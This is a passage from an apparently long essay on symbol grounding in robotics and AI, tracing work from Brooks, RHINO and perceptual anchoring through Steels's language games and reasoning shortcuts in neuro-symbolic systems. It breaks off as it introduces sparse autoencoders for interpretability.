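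In *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni (1993) agrees that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but says that these agents need not be robots, because an operating system or a database is also a real environment. His group built "softbots", programs that acted through a computer's ordinary commands. The softbot described in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) used commands for mail and file transfer to act, and internet search tools to sense its environment. Experiments were cheaper than with robots, and researchers could study planning with incomplete information without first solving computer vision.

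Brooks had argued two years earlier that a physical robot forces its designer to face every problem of perception and action. He also thought that only physical contact with the world could stop symbols from being explained by other symbols for ever, and the softbot does not answer that second point. The softbot also had an advantage over Herbert, because files come with names and somebody had already divided its world into units. It still had to update its beliefs, since files can change without warning. The text that language models learn from is more like Etzioni's files than like the desks Herbert searched.

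The most damaging objection turned out to be that the robots could do only a limited range of tasks. In 1990 Brooks listed unsolved problems, including how to make more than about a dozen behaviours cooperate and how to combine information from several senses. A year later he said that nobody could yet claim the approach would scale to arbitrarily complex systems, and that the same was true of symbolic AI. His group had tried and failed to produce new behaviours automatically through simulated evolution.

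Müller repeats three criticisms of these robots from a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The robots fail when they have to integrate sensor data over time in complicated ways, their tasks are difficult to change, and the finished system is hard to understand when too many simple machines interact. Commercial robots therefore usually add other kinds of layers above a reactive bottom layer. Brooks had dismissed early versions of this compromise, saying that they only slightly extended the limits of the reasoning system.

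The complaint about understanding also applies to neural networks. In Genghis, each machine has a clear job and a name that fits it. If a robot had a thousand such machines, every name might still be correct even though nobody could predict what the robot would do.

### Building without a model and looking for one

Brooks's evidence fits the maintenance explanation best. Allen and Herbert kept working among people who moved around and rearranged things because the robots stored almost nothing that could become false. But they also had different sensors from Shakey, much simpler jobs and no central planner, so we can't tell which difference explains their success. A fairer test would have compared two robots doing the same job, identical except that only one had a stored model.

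The evidence that named categories are the wrong units is weaker. Herbert had rules about doorways and a detector for soda-can-like objects, and Toto's landmarks were walls and corridors. These categories were narrow and tuned to the job, but anyone could name them. The robots also show that a machine can act sensibly without symbols that refer to things, but that doesn't establish that Shakey failed because its symbols meant nothing to it.

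Premise 2 of the argument against interpretability is that competent perception and action don't use the categories people name. Brooks showed only that some competent action can do without them. His robots also lacked central models by design, so the lack of a model wasn't something anyone discovered by searching a competent robot for one. Herbert, for example, kept no information for longer than three seconds because its builders chose that limit.

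Nobody makes that decision for a trained network. In 1990 Brooks warned in a footnote that his work was "completely unrelated to what is popularly known as Neural Networks". One could still connect the two by arguing that training settles on the simplest solution that works, and that his robots show how simple a solution without a model can be. This argument is reasonable for a network that only has to avoid walls, but much less convincing for a language model, which takes advice, solves problems and uses language. Kirsh lists all three among the things that seem to need concepts.

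Kirsh also gives an example that should worry anyone who labels features. In a building where all the doors have right angles, a robot could recognise them by a top right corner and a bottom left corner in suitable positions. Within that building, this cue picks out every door and nothing else. A researcher who found the corresponding state inside a trained robot would probably label it "door". Every test there would support the label, whether the researcher looked for what activated the state or switched it on to make the robot drive through a door. The mistake would appear only if somebody installed a new kind of door or the robot tipped over.

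## Later robots that tied symbols to their sensors

Some roboticists kept using symbols after Brooks. During the 1990s, Hector Levesque, Raymond Reiter and their colleagues at the University of Toronto continued to work with the logic of McCarthy and Hayes, and called their programme cognitive robotics.

Reiter handled the frame problem with one axiom per property, rather than one for almost every pair of action and property. Each axiom lists every action that can make its property true or false. If none of those actions happens, the property stays as it was. As with the lists in STRIPS, someone still has to think of every cause.

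The Toronto group also developed GOLOG, a language for programming robots in this logic. The programmer writes an outline of a task, with conditions and procedures that can call themselves. GOLOG turns this outline into a sequence of elementary actions that provably does what the user asked.

### A tour guide in Bonn

The best-known robot to use GOLOG was RHINO, a 300-pound machine that gave tours of the Deutsches Museum Bonn for six days in May 1997. *Experiences with an interactive museum tour-guide robot* (Burgard, Cremers and colleagues, 1999) reports that more than 2,000 visitors took a tour. GOLOG turned a request such as "give tour number three" into steps such as moving to exhibit five, displaying a picture and playing a recording, according to *The Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot* (Burgard, Cremers and colleagues, 1998).

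RHINO worked in a museum that had not been painted to suit it. Its laser and cameras couldn't detect the glass cases around the exhibits, and its sonar detected them unreliably. Visitors left stools in the passages. Sometimes more than a hundred people surrounded the robot, and a few tried to drive it towards a staircase.

Shakey had stored one estimate of its position, with a margin of error. RHINO stored a probability for every position and heading it might have. After a sensor reading *s*, it updated the probability of each location *l* by Bayes' rule:

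$$P(l \mid s) = \alpha \, P(s \mid l) \, P(l)$$

Here α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose RHINO is equally likely to be at A or B, and gets a reading that is four times as likely at A as at B. The probabilities become 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. RHINO doesn't have to determine its position from a single reading, and later readings can reverse the result.

This method failed in crowds, because a row of people produces laser readings similar to those from a wall. The team made RHINO ignore most readings that would make it less certain of its position. If the next reading is four times as likely at B, accepting it would put the probabilities back to 0.5 each, so RHINO discards it. Under this rule, a robot that assigned a high probability to the wrong position would discard the evidence of its mistake, so the team also let through a few randomly chosen readings.

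RHINO's position error was below 15 centimetres at all 118 reference points. Burgard and colleagues knew of only one occasion in the six days when the error exceeded the robot's 30-centimetre safety margin. In one run of four and a half hours, RHINO covered 1.6 kilometres. Feigenbaum thinks Shakey travelled less than that in total.

The exhibits didn't move, so once RHINO knew its own position, "exhibit five" was just a point on a map. The team had supplied that map, including the glass cases that the sensors missed. Stools were only occupied cells in a grid, so the planner didn't need names for them. Whenever RHINO reached an exhibit, it reverted to the original map so that it wouldn't avoid a blocked passage for ever. It never had to decide whether a stool was the one it had passed ten minutes earlier, the kind of question that Shakey's box routine got wrong. Beetz, Arbuckle and colleagues,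 who included several of RHINO's builders, say in *Integrated, Plan-Based Control of Autonomous Robots in Human Environments* (2001) that tasks like this one were "carefully chosen" and made great demands on navigation.

### Keeping track of one cup

Anchoring is a problem that RHINO could avoid. *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data* (Coradeschi and Saffiotti, 2000) defines it as linking a symbol to the percepts that come from one particular object, and keeping that link correct over time. A percept is a set of measurements that the robot's software assumes come from one object.

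Every robot with a symbolic planner had needed some way to tie its symbols to its sensor data. But each team had solved the problem for its own robot, and the solution was "hidden in the code", as Saffiotti (2004) put it in *Perceptual Anchoring*. One example is Shakey's rule of giving a box the name of the nearest known object.

Coradeschi and Saffiotti represented the link between a symbol and sensor data as a separate data structure, called an anchor. According to Coradeschi and Loutfi in *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, an anchor contains a symbol, a percept and a signature, which is the best current estimate of the object's properties. A separate table lists which measured values count as "green", "large" and so on.

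Suppose that a planner needs cup-22, which it describes as a green cup:

1. *Find* searches the camera image for a region whose shape and colour fit the description. It creates an anchor that links the name cup-22 to that region and records the cup's colour and position.
2. *Track* updates the anchor from each new image as the robot moves.
3. Somebody puts a cereal box in front of the cup. No region fits any more, but the anchor keeps the last known colour and position, so the planner can still make plans about the cup.
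4. The robot drives around the box, and a green cup comes into view close to the recorded position. *Reacquire* compares it with the signature and attaches the new region to the old anchor.

Suppose a second green cup stands 30 centimetres from the first, and after the robot drives around the box, its estimate of its own position could be off by half a metre. Either cup could then be cup-22. Shakey would have picked the nearer one and carried on, whereas an anchoring system can detect that there are two candidates and respond to the ambiguity.

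Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues tested this with gas bottles in *Have another look*, because they had in mind a robot that searches burnt buildings for dangerous ones. Their robot anchored a bottle with a mark on it, drove out into a corridor and came back. By then its position error was too large for it to tell which of two bottles it had anchored, and the mark was facing away. The robot halted its main plan and made a new one to look at both bottles from other sides until it found the mark. The method also worked when the experimenters moved the bottles or added one out of the robot's view.

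With two identical bottles, the robot corrected its own position and then relied on the bottle's last recorded location. This worked, but if someone had swapped the bottles in the meantime, the robot would have gone to the wrong one without any sign of trouble. Broxvall and colleagues don't try to solve the case where two objects fit every part of a description that should pick out only one. More looking won't help then, and the robot needs a better description.

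Deciding when to stop tracking an object is also hard. One robot in Coradeschi and Loutfi's review patrolled a corridor, found garbage cans with its camera and recorded their smells with an electronic nose. Each anchor had a "life" value that fell whenever the robot didn't see the can where it expected to, and the software deleted the anchor when the value reached zero. If the value falls too fast, the robot loses what it has recorded about a can that is only out of sight, but if it falls too slowly, the database fills up with cans that are no longer there. Coradeschi and Loutfi write that it isn't clear, even in principle, when an anchor should be deleted.

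Anchoring handles much of the maintenance that Shakey couldn't manage, and it makes some mistakes detectable. It doesn't explain where "green" and "cup" come from. Coradeschi and Loutfi limit anchoring to particular physical objects and treat general properties as part of Harnad's wider problem. The corridor robot's vision program recognised garbage cans because people had trained it to. Noisy, changing surroundings still caused anchoring errors, which Mininger (2019) was working on correcting.

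### Robots that invented words

Luc Steels, a Belgian AI researcher, wanted robots that made up their own categories. In his Talking Heads experiment of 1999 to 2001, software agents looked at real scenes through cameras that could turn and tilt. *The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) describes how the agents could move over the internet between sites in Antwerp, Brussels, Paris, Tokyo, London and elsewhere, and built up a shared vocabulary by playing language games. People could join in and influence the languages.

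Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, explains the method with a later version, in which robots name coloured samples on a table. The agents start with no words and no colour categories. In each round:

1. One agent, the speaker, picks a sample and looks for a colour category that fits it and none of the others. If there isn't one, the agent creates a new category around that colour.
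2. The speaker says its word for the category. If it has no word, it strings together random syllables, such as "wabado".
3. The hearer looks up the word and points to the sample that it fits best.
4. If the hearer is right, both agents raise the score of that word for that category and lower the scores of its rivals. If not, the score falls. A hearer that didn't have the word can learn it from the correction.

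Agents used successful words more often, which made those words more successful, so a group of 20 agents settled on one vocabulary and eventually won almost every round. Their colour categories also became more alike. When agents only practised telling colours apart, without talking, their categories varied much more.

An observer could learn what "wabado" means by recording which samples the agents use it for. Unlike Shakey's predicates, the word is grounded before any person can understand it.

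Steels thinks Shakey used grounded symbols but that their meanings came from its designers. In his view, training a robot on labelled examples doesn't fix this, because people still choose the examples and supply the categories. In the language games, people provide neither the examples nor the categories, so he declared the symbol grounding problem solved.

Three years earlier, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi had set a standard that makes such a claim very hard to defend. Under their rule of "zero semantical commitment", a machine may start with sensors, memory and learning procedures, but not with anything that already has meaning, and nobody may give it meanings later. They reviewed eight proposed solutions, including Harnad's, and concluded that all eight broke the rule. Harnad's neural networks, for instance, learn either from examples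 that a person has sorted or with built-in biases that a person has chosen, and a person then has to check whether the resulting categories make sense.

One of the eight was a guessing game by Paul Vogt, who had worked with Steels. Taddeo and Floridi argue that it shows how two robots can come to share symbols that already have meaning for each of them, but not how a symbol first gets its meaning. They compare it to sending more people to learn Chinese from Harnad's dictionary. This seems unfair to the colour game, where each category comes from camera data and the agents can fail by pointing at the wrong thing, because a dictionary gives its readers nothing to point at.

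They make a better argument against a different proposal. They argue that if a programmer decides what counts as success, the programmer has supplied the purpose that the robot's categories serve. This applies to Steels too, because his team wrote the rules of the game and chose the samples. When the team put out only shades of blue, the agents developed fine distinctions among blues.

It's hard to see what would meet this standard, though, since even children get their biases from evolution and their words from adults. Taddeo and Floridi grant that a method can fail their test and still work perfectly well in a machine. Their condition concerns where meaning comes from, so someone who only wants to know whether "wabado" reliably picks out a certain blue can ignore it.

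A more practical limitation is that naming a colour in plain view uses very little of what symbols can do. In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Cangelosi thinks research is most needed on how to get from signs tied directly to things to symbols that relate to other symbols. Steels reports experiments with spatial terms and some grammar, but an agent with a word for a colour can do far less with it than STRIPS could do with BOX2, which it could use in a plan it had never made before.

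### Which symbols a planner needs

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, start from planning instead. They assume that a robot already has skills, such as opening a door or picking up a bottle, and prove a theorem specifying which symbols it needs to plan with them.

A state is a complete list of the robot's low-level measurements. A symbol is a name for a set of states, together with a test for whether the current state is in the set. Each skill *o* has a set *I* of states in which it can start. For any set of states *X*, the image Im(*X*, *o*) is the set of all states the robot might end up in if it uses the skill from a state in *X*.

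Suppose that the robot is somewhere in the set *Z* and plans to use skill 1 and then skill 2. The plan is certain to be executable exactly when

$$Z \subseteq I_1 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Im}(Z, o_1) \subseteq I_2$$

Skill 1 must be able to start from every state the robot might be in, and skill 2 must be able to start from every state skill 1 might leave it in. A longer plan requires computing the image after each skill and checking it against the next skill's starting set. A goal can be checked the same way, by treating it as a final skill that can start only in the goal states.

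So a robot that can represent every skill's starting set and compute the images can check any plan. Because the condition is both necessary and sufficient, any other correct test has to express the same conditions. The skills therefore determine which symbols the planner needs, and nobody has to make up a vocabulary.

Take a robot in front of a door. Let *x* be its distance from the doorway in metres, with negative numbers on the far side, and let θ be the angle of the door, with 0° for shut. It has two skills:

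| Skill | Can start when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Push | *x* is between 0.5 and 1.0 | θ is between 70° and 90°; *x* is unchanged |
| Drive through | *x* is between 0 and 2, and θ is at least 60° | *x* is between −1.2 and −0.8; θ is unchanged |

The door is shut, and the robot is between 0.6 and 0.9 metres away. Push can start from anywhere in that range. The image of Push is every state with *x* between 0.6 and 0.9 and θ between 70° and 90°. All of these states are in the starting set of Drive through, so the plan is certain to work.

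If Push were less reliable and could leave the door anywhere between 50° and 90°, the plan would fail the test because the robot can't get through at 55°, but it would still be worth trying. Konidaris and colleagues have a second version of the theory for such cases, which replaces sets with probability distributions. If all angles from 50° to 90° are equally likely, the probability that Drive through can start is 30/40, or 75%, because the door is open wide enough over 30 of the 40 degrees.

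A programmer would probably have chosen similar symbols, such as AT(DOOR), OPEN(DOOR) and one for the next room. But most people would say that a door at 30° is open, and this robot can't drive through it. The robot also has two different sets of angles that a person would call "open", those it can drive through and those its own push produces. A slimmer robot that fits through at 40° would need a different symbol for the same door. None of the symbols represents the door's colour, since neither skill depends on it.

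The theorem more or less supports Brooks's argument that the right description of a scene depends on the task. It also implies that a robot that has to string separate skills together needs discrete categories, although these may not match the words in a dictionary. This contradicts the conclusion people often draw from Brooks's argument, that symbols are the wrong tool.

Konidaris and colleagues also built this into a real robot, which learned its symbols from 3D scans, map locations and its joint angles, and then planned with them. One symbol helped determine whether the robot could take a bottle out of a cupboard. The researchers plotted the sensor data behind that symbol and interpreted the symbol as "the door is open". That label looks right, but people added it after the robot had learned the symbol. A more literal label might be "the arm can reach the bottle".

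People still have to provide the skills or a way to learn them, so by choosing the skills they still partly choose the vocabulary. The method works best for skills that end in much the same condition wherever they begin, or that change a few measurements and leave the rest alone. If each starting state led to its own arbitrary end state, the image would be an endless list of special cases, and no useful set of symbols would exist. *Learning Portable Representations*, a later paper that tries to make the symbols more general, calls their lack of generality a major shortcoming, because they are tied to the current task.

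### Neural networks that find symbols

Current systems often use a neural network to find symbols and a conventional planner to plan with them. Ugur, Ahmetoglu and colleagues review dozens of these systems in *Neuro-Symbolic Robotics*. In some, people still write the predicates, and the network only learns to recognise from camera images when each one is true. According to the review, this is effective where it applies, but the fixed predicates and rules confine it to well-structured environments and tasks.

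In other systems, the network learns the symbols. One of these, DeepSym, receives an image of an object and predicts what will happen when the robot acts on it. The network has a narrow middle layer whose units can only be 0 or 1. With three units, it could distinguish at most eight kinds of object, so its predictions would be most accurate if objects that behave alike shared a code. A ball and a can on its side might both get 101, because both roll when pushed. A second program turns the codes into rules that a standard planner can use.

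DeepSym's symbols included ones for pushable, rollable and insertable objects, and the robot used them to plan how to build towers of different heights. The researchers must have supplied these English labels, since the network produces only strings of bits. But the labels are easy to test, because if 101 means "rollable", a new object with that code should roll.

Ugur and colleagues point out that a network trained only to sort images by similarity may learn categories that are useless for planning. Training it to predict the effect of one action gives better categories, though not necessarily the best ones for a long plan, so some recent systems train for success at planning itself. Other systems use a model trained on images and text to name the actions a robot has learned.

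The experiments are still modest. DeepSym and its successors worked on tabletops, and the version that handles relations between several objects used only simple shapes. Most systems that discover object categories start with a fixed list of actions, and many that discover actions start with human demonstrations or ready-made predicates.

### What got fixed

These robots provide a rough test of the three explanations for why the early ones failed. The evidence best supports the maintenance explanation, because symbols largely started to work once engineers automated the link to the sensors. RHINO planned in logic in a crowded building that nobody had simplified for it, and its main improvement over Shakey was in how it estimated its position. Anchoring automated a similar link for individual objects, although in much smaller tests.

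RHINO is also evidence against the strong form of the wrong-units explanation, which holds that robots won't make progress while they keep human categories. Its planner used ordinary names for exhibits and worked well. But RHINO was a tour guide and never had to pick up an exhibit. For robots that handle objects, the theorem about skills supports a weaker version, in which a human category such as "open" can be nearly right but set the wrong angle at which a door counts as open.

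It is harder to say whether the early symbols failed because they meant nothing to the machine. A proper test would compare two robots with the same categories, one that learned them through its own sensors and one that got them from a programmer. None of these experiments made that comparison. Steels's agents show that a machine can develop its own categories, but not that those categories work better than ones supplied by a programmer.

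None of these robots was general-purpose. SRI prepared Shakey's rooms, and the later teams instead prepared a map of one museum, a detector for garbage cans, a game with coloured samples, or a set of skills. But some of the later robots worked in ordinary buildings, on tasks that suited them. Premise 1 of the argument against interpretability, that robots with human-written symbols failed outside prepared settings, is therefore too strong as stated.

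The robots that learned their symbols are a closer parallel to neural network interpretability than Shakey is. They developed their categories through training or practice, without being given a vocabulary, and people examined and named the categories afterwards.

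## Why a name on an internal variable does not fix its meaning

People named DeepSym's codes after the network had learned them. Programmers of symbolic systems instead named a predicate or procedure first, then wrote code that they hoped would justify the name. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976) complained that the code often did not justify it.

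McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". Jocelyn Paine's 2009 column *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, which borrows McDermott's title, explains that they describe what a programmer would like the code to do, which may not be what it does. Typical examples were "theorem" and "understand". McDermott admitted to making the same kind of mistake himself.

In McDermott's test, a programmer who has called a program's main loop UNDERSTAND renames it G0034 and tries to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. Until the programmer has done this, the original name is "merely begging the question", McDermott writes in a passage quoted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023).

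McDermott discussed "is a", a popular name for the link between an entry such as CANARY and an entry such as BIRD. If the link is renamed G0071, all that remains is a pointer along which the program copies facts from one entry to another. The program may correctly conclude that canaries have wings, but it will also conclude that penguins fly unless somebody adds an exception. Shakey's PUSHABLE, which was only a guess, would also lose much of its apparent meaning if it were renamed.

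A part renamed for the test may still have a meaning. An observer could work out a name for G0034 from scratch, as with Toto's nodes, and interpretability researchers have to do this anyway. The risk of wishful naming returns when someone calls neuron 1,204 "dog" and others start to rely on the name.

### The sprinkler and the pavement

In the post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth uses this kind of doubt to argue against the idea that symbolic systems are easier to understand than neural networks.

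Its example is a small diagram of causes. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram seems easy to understand, and a program can use it to calculate, say, the probability that it rained if the pavement is slippery.

If we replace the five names with X1 to X5 and keep all the arrows and probabilities, the program calculates exactly what it did before, but a reader can no longer tell that it is about pavements. X1 might be the exam period, which makes students both work late and drink more coffee. Either can leave them short of sleep (X4), and then they make mistakes (X5). Readers could understand the diagram largely because of its English labels, which play no part in the calculation.

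The labels can also be wrong. Suppose the program gets its value for "sprinkler" from the timer that controls the sprinkler. If somebody turns off the water, the variable stays "on" because it records only the timer's state. Wentworth argued in the comments that variables in ordinary programs often diverge from what they supposedly represent, and that many common bugs are of this kind.

Some commenters on *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* thought that human engineering solves the problem, since people choose what each symbol stands for and define how it depends on the input. Wentworth replied that large programs written by people can be uninterpretable too, but accepted that the problem is much worse for automatically generated systems of the same size. A commenter pointed out that this concession undermines the title. Another objection was that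 a mismatch caused by human error is easier to correct than one caused by an opaque labelling process.

Wentworth's better reply was that we have to compare systems that can do the same job. Nobody can write by hand a logical model that does everything a deep network does. If a program learns the logical model from data instead, the model's variables have no names, just like neurons. One of the more sympathetic commenters on *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* agreed that the difference is then mostly one of degree, but still thought the title was too strong.

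Another commenter offered the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software and an epidemic simulator as counterexamples. All three are large symbolic models that people wrote and can understand, even if no one person understands all of any one of them. But a game engine draws a wall from its variable for the wall, so the two always match, whereas a robot's variable has to match a wall that already exists. These programs show that people can keep a very large set of symbols legible, but they don't involve the matching problem that gave Shakey trouble.

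The title seems too strong. A person who wrote the sprinkler program can look up where each value comes from, an advantage over someone faced with ten thousand unnamed neurons. But Wentworth's argument does work against the weaker, common assumption that a variable with a readable name needs no checking.

### Cars, elephants and messages between modules

In a separate discussion on LessWrong, the forum where Wentworth's post appeared, one writer compared trained networks to elephants and systems that engineers design from parts to cars. The writer doubted that taking elephants apart is a better route to safe AI than building cars. One option for a designed system is a neuro-symbolic one like DeepSym, which pairs a neural network with a symbolic planner.

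A critic replied that nobody has yet built a symbolic system with meaning of its own, because people supply the meaning that seems to be in the machine. The critic compared existing systems to the car in *The Flintstones*, which looks like a car only if you hide the legs of the people running underneath. On this view, the reason to study animals such as elephants is to learn how to build a system that doesn't depend on people for its meaning.

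The two then argued about whether knowing a system's structure helps. The author said that much of interpretability concerns how a network *uses* its concepts in a larger procedure, and that symbolic methods can make this procedure modular. The critic thought modules help little unless we know what the messages between them mean. Training a network to produce certain symbols doesn't guarantee that they mean what we intended, so somebody has to find the right structures inside the network and connect the symbols to them.

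Suppose a car's perception module can send the message RED-LIGHT, and its driving module brakes whenever it receives that message. An engineer can prove that the driving module always brakes on RED-LIGHT, but the proof doesn't show which street scenes produce the message. McDermott ridiculed a similar hope in a 1976 paper. According to Paine, one target of the paper was the belief that AI's problems would be solved if only program modules could talk to each other in natural language.

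The author didn't accept that interpretability is necessary for good grounding. A system's symbols might be well grounded without anyone having verified it, and people might gain justified confidence in other ways, such as a better theory of training or careful experiments. This seems right, but whatever method people use, they still have to check the messages as well as the modules, which was the critic's main point.

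### Right sums from wrong digits

Emanuele Marconato and colleagues formalize the critic's worry in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. They mostly consider systems in which a neural network predicts concepts from an input and a fixed, human-written rule turns those concepts into an answer. Training usually rewards only correct answers, because labeling the concepts in every input is expensive.

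They define a reasoning shortcut as a case where such a system gets accurate answers, in accordance with the rule, by grounding the concepts incorrectly. Write *g* for the true concepts in an input, α(*g*) for the concepts that the network reports, and β for the rule. The system fits its training data perfectly if

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data.}$$

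The correct solution is α(*g*) = *g*. Any other α that satisfies the equation is a shortcut, so the number of shortcuts is the number of solutions minus one.

Their simplest example uses pictures of handwritten digits. The network looks at each picture separately and reports a digit from 0 to 9, and the rule adds the two reports. There are only two training examples:

- a picture of a 4 and a picture of a 5, with the answer 9
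- a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 2, with the answer 5

If the network gives the same report for all pictures of the same digit, it has 10 possible reports for each of four digits, or 10,000 possible assignments. To get 9, it can report any digit from 0 to 9 for the 4, which fixes its report for the 5, so there are 10 ways. To get 5, it can report any digit from 0 to 5 for the 3, which fixes its report for the other digit, so there are 6 ways. Therefore 10 × 6 = 60 assignments fit both examples, and 59 of them are wrong.

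One of the 59 gets every digit wrong, reporting 4 for a 2, 1 for a 3, 3 for a 4 and 6 for a 5. It still gets both training answers right, because it computes 4 + 5 as 3 + 6 = 9 and 3 + 2 as 1 + 4 = 5. If you show it a 5 and a 2, it adds 6 and 4 and answers 10 instead of 7.

More informative training labels reduce the count:

| Training labels | Assignments that fit | Wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 | 59 |
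| The two sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 | 14 |
| The two sums and the two products | 4 | 3 |
| The two sums, plus 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, two fives can make 10 only if the network reports 5 for a five. The 4, the 3 and the 2 then follow from the other sums. Supplying the products as well as the sums still allows three wrong assignments, because exchanging 4 and 5, 2 and 3, or both pairs leaves each pair's sum and product unchanged. Marconato and colleagues mistakenly say that supplying both leaves only the correct assignment.

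### When more data doesn't help

Training on enough different sums removes the digit problem, at least for a network that processes each picture separately. In other tasks, shortcuts remain even if the training data contain every possible combination of concepts.

Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. There are four possible situations: neither, a pedestrian only, a red light only, or both. The network has to report "neither" correctly, because any other report would stop the car. But it can report each of the other three situations as any of the three, because the car should stop in all of them. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments that make the car stop exactly when it should, and 26 of them mislabel at least one situation.

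If *M* combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, they multiply the count by $M^M$, so ten such combinations multiply it by ten billion.

One of the car's 26 shortcuts swaps pedestrians and red lights. The swap makes no difference until somebody reuses the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on when pedestrians are in the road. A formal proof that the system always stops for PEDESTRIAN would not prevent this, because the proof would apply to whatever the network labels PEDESTRIAN.

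Marconato and colleagues trace the number of shortcuts to four things:

- **The rule.** If the answer were 2 × red light + pedestrian, with each concept counted as 0 or 1, every situation would have its own answer and there would be no shortcuts.
- **The training data.** Extra sums helped with the digits because they showed the same digits in new combinations.
- **The training goal.** A network that also has to redraw the picture from its report can't use one report for two digits that look different.
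- **What the network is able to learn.** A network that sees both digits at once can report them in the wrong order without changing the sum, but one that processes each picture separately can't.

The most direct remedy is to train the network on inputs labelled with the concepts they contain. This can take a lot of work, and in the worst case people would have to annotate every combination of concepts. A version that needs fewer labels gives the network a few labelled examples of each concept and has it classify new inputs by their similarity to these. People can also add constraints to the rule. For example, if the rule forbids red and green lights from appearing together, a network that classifies pedestrians as red lights will break it when a pedestrian crosses in front of a green light. Adding constraints doesn't work when the task is addition, because a different rule would no longer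 be addition.

These remedies work better on toy problems than on real driving images. Supervising the concepts and using labelled examples prevented all shortcuts in the digit tasks and in two artificial tasks with simple shapes. On BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images, researchers have tried four of the ten remedies in the review, including those two, and none prevented every shortcut.

Another option is to identify concepts the network might have wrong. A method called bears trains several networks, usually five to ten, and pushes them toward different solutions. If one confuses pedestrians with red lights and another does the reverse, their averaged prediction is uncertain about both. If all of them agree about green lights, that concept is probably sound, though they could all have learned the same shortcut.

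It isn't clear how common shortcuts are in real applications, but the review cites many cases in benchmarks. In one, a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error, had to collect a pickaxe and a gem in either order, then reach a door without touching lava. The agent could swap the concepts "pickaxe" and "gem" without affecting its score, but the swap could cause problems when it reused those concepts in other tasks.

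### Naming the concepts afterwards

In all these examples the names came first. An interpretability researcher would instead look at what the digit network outputs for each picture and then name the outputs. If it outputs 6 for every picture of a five and for nothing else, the researcher would call that output "five".

Whether renaming the reports works depends on the shortcut. Of the 59 wrong assignments in the digit example, 35 give a different report for each of the four digits, so a researcher with labelled pictures could rename the reports correctly. The other 24 use one report for two digits. If the network reports 4 for both twos and fives, for example, no single digit is the right name for that report, although "two or five" would be accurate. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* warns that renaming fails in such cases, and that networks often merge concepts.

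A label that correctly describes what activates an internal state may mislead someone who wants to know what the state does, and vice versa. Suppose a network's internal output is 6 for every picture of a five, and a researcher renames this output "five". The new name correctly describes the pictures that produce the output, but the addition rule still adds 6. If the researcher sets the output by hand and pairs it with a 0, the answer will be 6.

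Most neural networks have no hand-written rule, so they learn how to use their concepts as well as how to recognise them. This makes more shortcuts possible. Marconato and colleagues describe a network trained to classify whether the sum of two digits is odd. Its training data contain every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. The network could assign 0 to every even digit and 1 to every odd digit, and learn to subtract the second value from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but gives −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one.

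The paper counts both the concepts and the rule as wrong here because the programmers wanted the concepts to be the ten separate digits and the rule to be addition. A researcher who examined the network without knowing this would probably label the two reports "even" and "odd", and would be correct. A shortcut uses concepts other than the intended ones, but those concepts may still be readable.

The result supports the argument against interpretability less than it may seem to. In the traffic example, "pedestrian" and "red light" are the right units, but their names can be swapped. Premise 2 is a different claim, that human categories are the wrong units for perception and action. The result does show that we can't infer that a network contains the concept of a pedestrian from the fact that it always stops for pedestrians, because the concept might instead be "reason to stop".

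Although 59 of the 60 assignments are wrong, a network won't necessarily learn a wrong one 98% of the time. Most of the theory assumes that the network can learn any assignment, but a real network learns some much more easily than others. A network that already recognises shapes from earlier training may readily separate pedestrians from traffic lights even if its current task doesn't require it to.

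Marconato and colleagues expect something like reasoning shortcuts in large models trained on huge numbers of captioned images. This training resembles two of their remedies, since captions often name the concepts and the model has many different tasks, but they cite evidence that these models still get some basic visual concepts wrong. It is an open question whether the models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, because the theory covers only systems with separate parts for recognising concepts and for using them.

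The practical difficulty in labelling a network's states is choosing the right tests, as it was with Kirsh's robot that recognised doors by their corners. If a researcher has labelled a state in the car's network "red light", but it is active for both pedestrians and red lights, more pictures of red lights won't expose the mistake, whereas a picture of a pedestrian at a green light would.

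## Labelled features found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as sums of a few directions. It starts with no list of concepts, whereas someone who checks a car's network for "red light" has already decided what to look for. People name the directions once the autoencoder has learned them, or have another model do it.

### Learning the dictionary

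Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, brought the method to wide attention with *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its input. The first half, the encoder, takes an activation *x* and calculates how strongly each feature *i* is present:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

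Here $W_e$ is a table of learned weights, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, and the full list of them is the dictionary. It usually has several times more entries than the activation has numbers, since superposition would pack many features into few neurons. Training adjusts both halves to minimise the loss:

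$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

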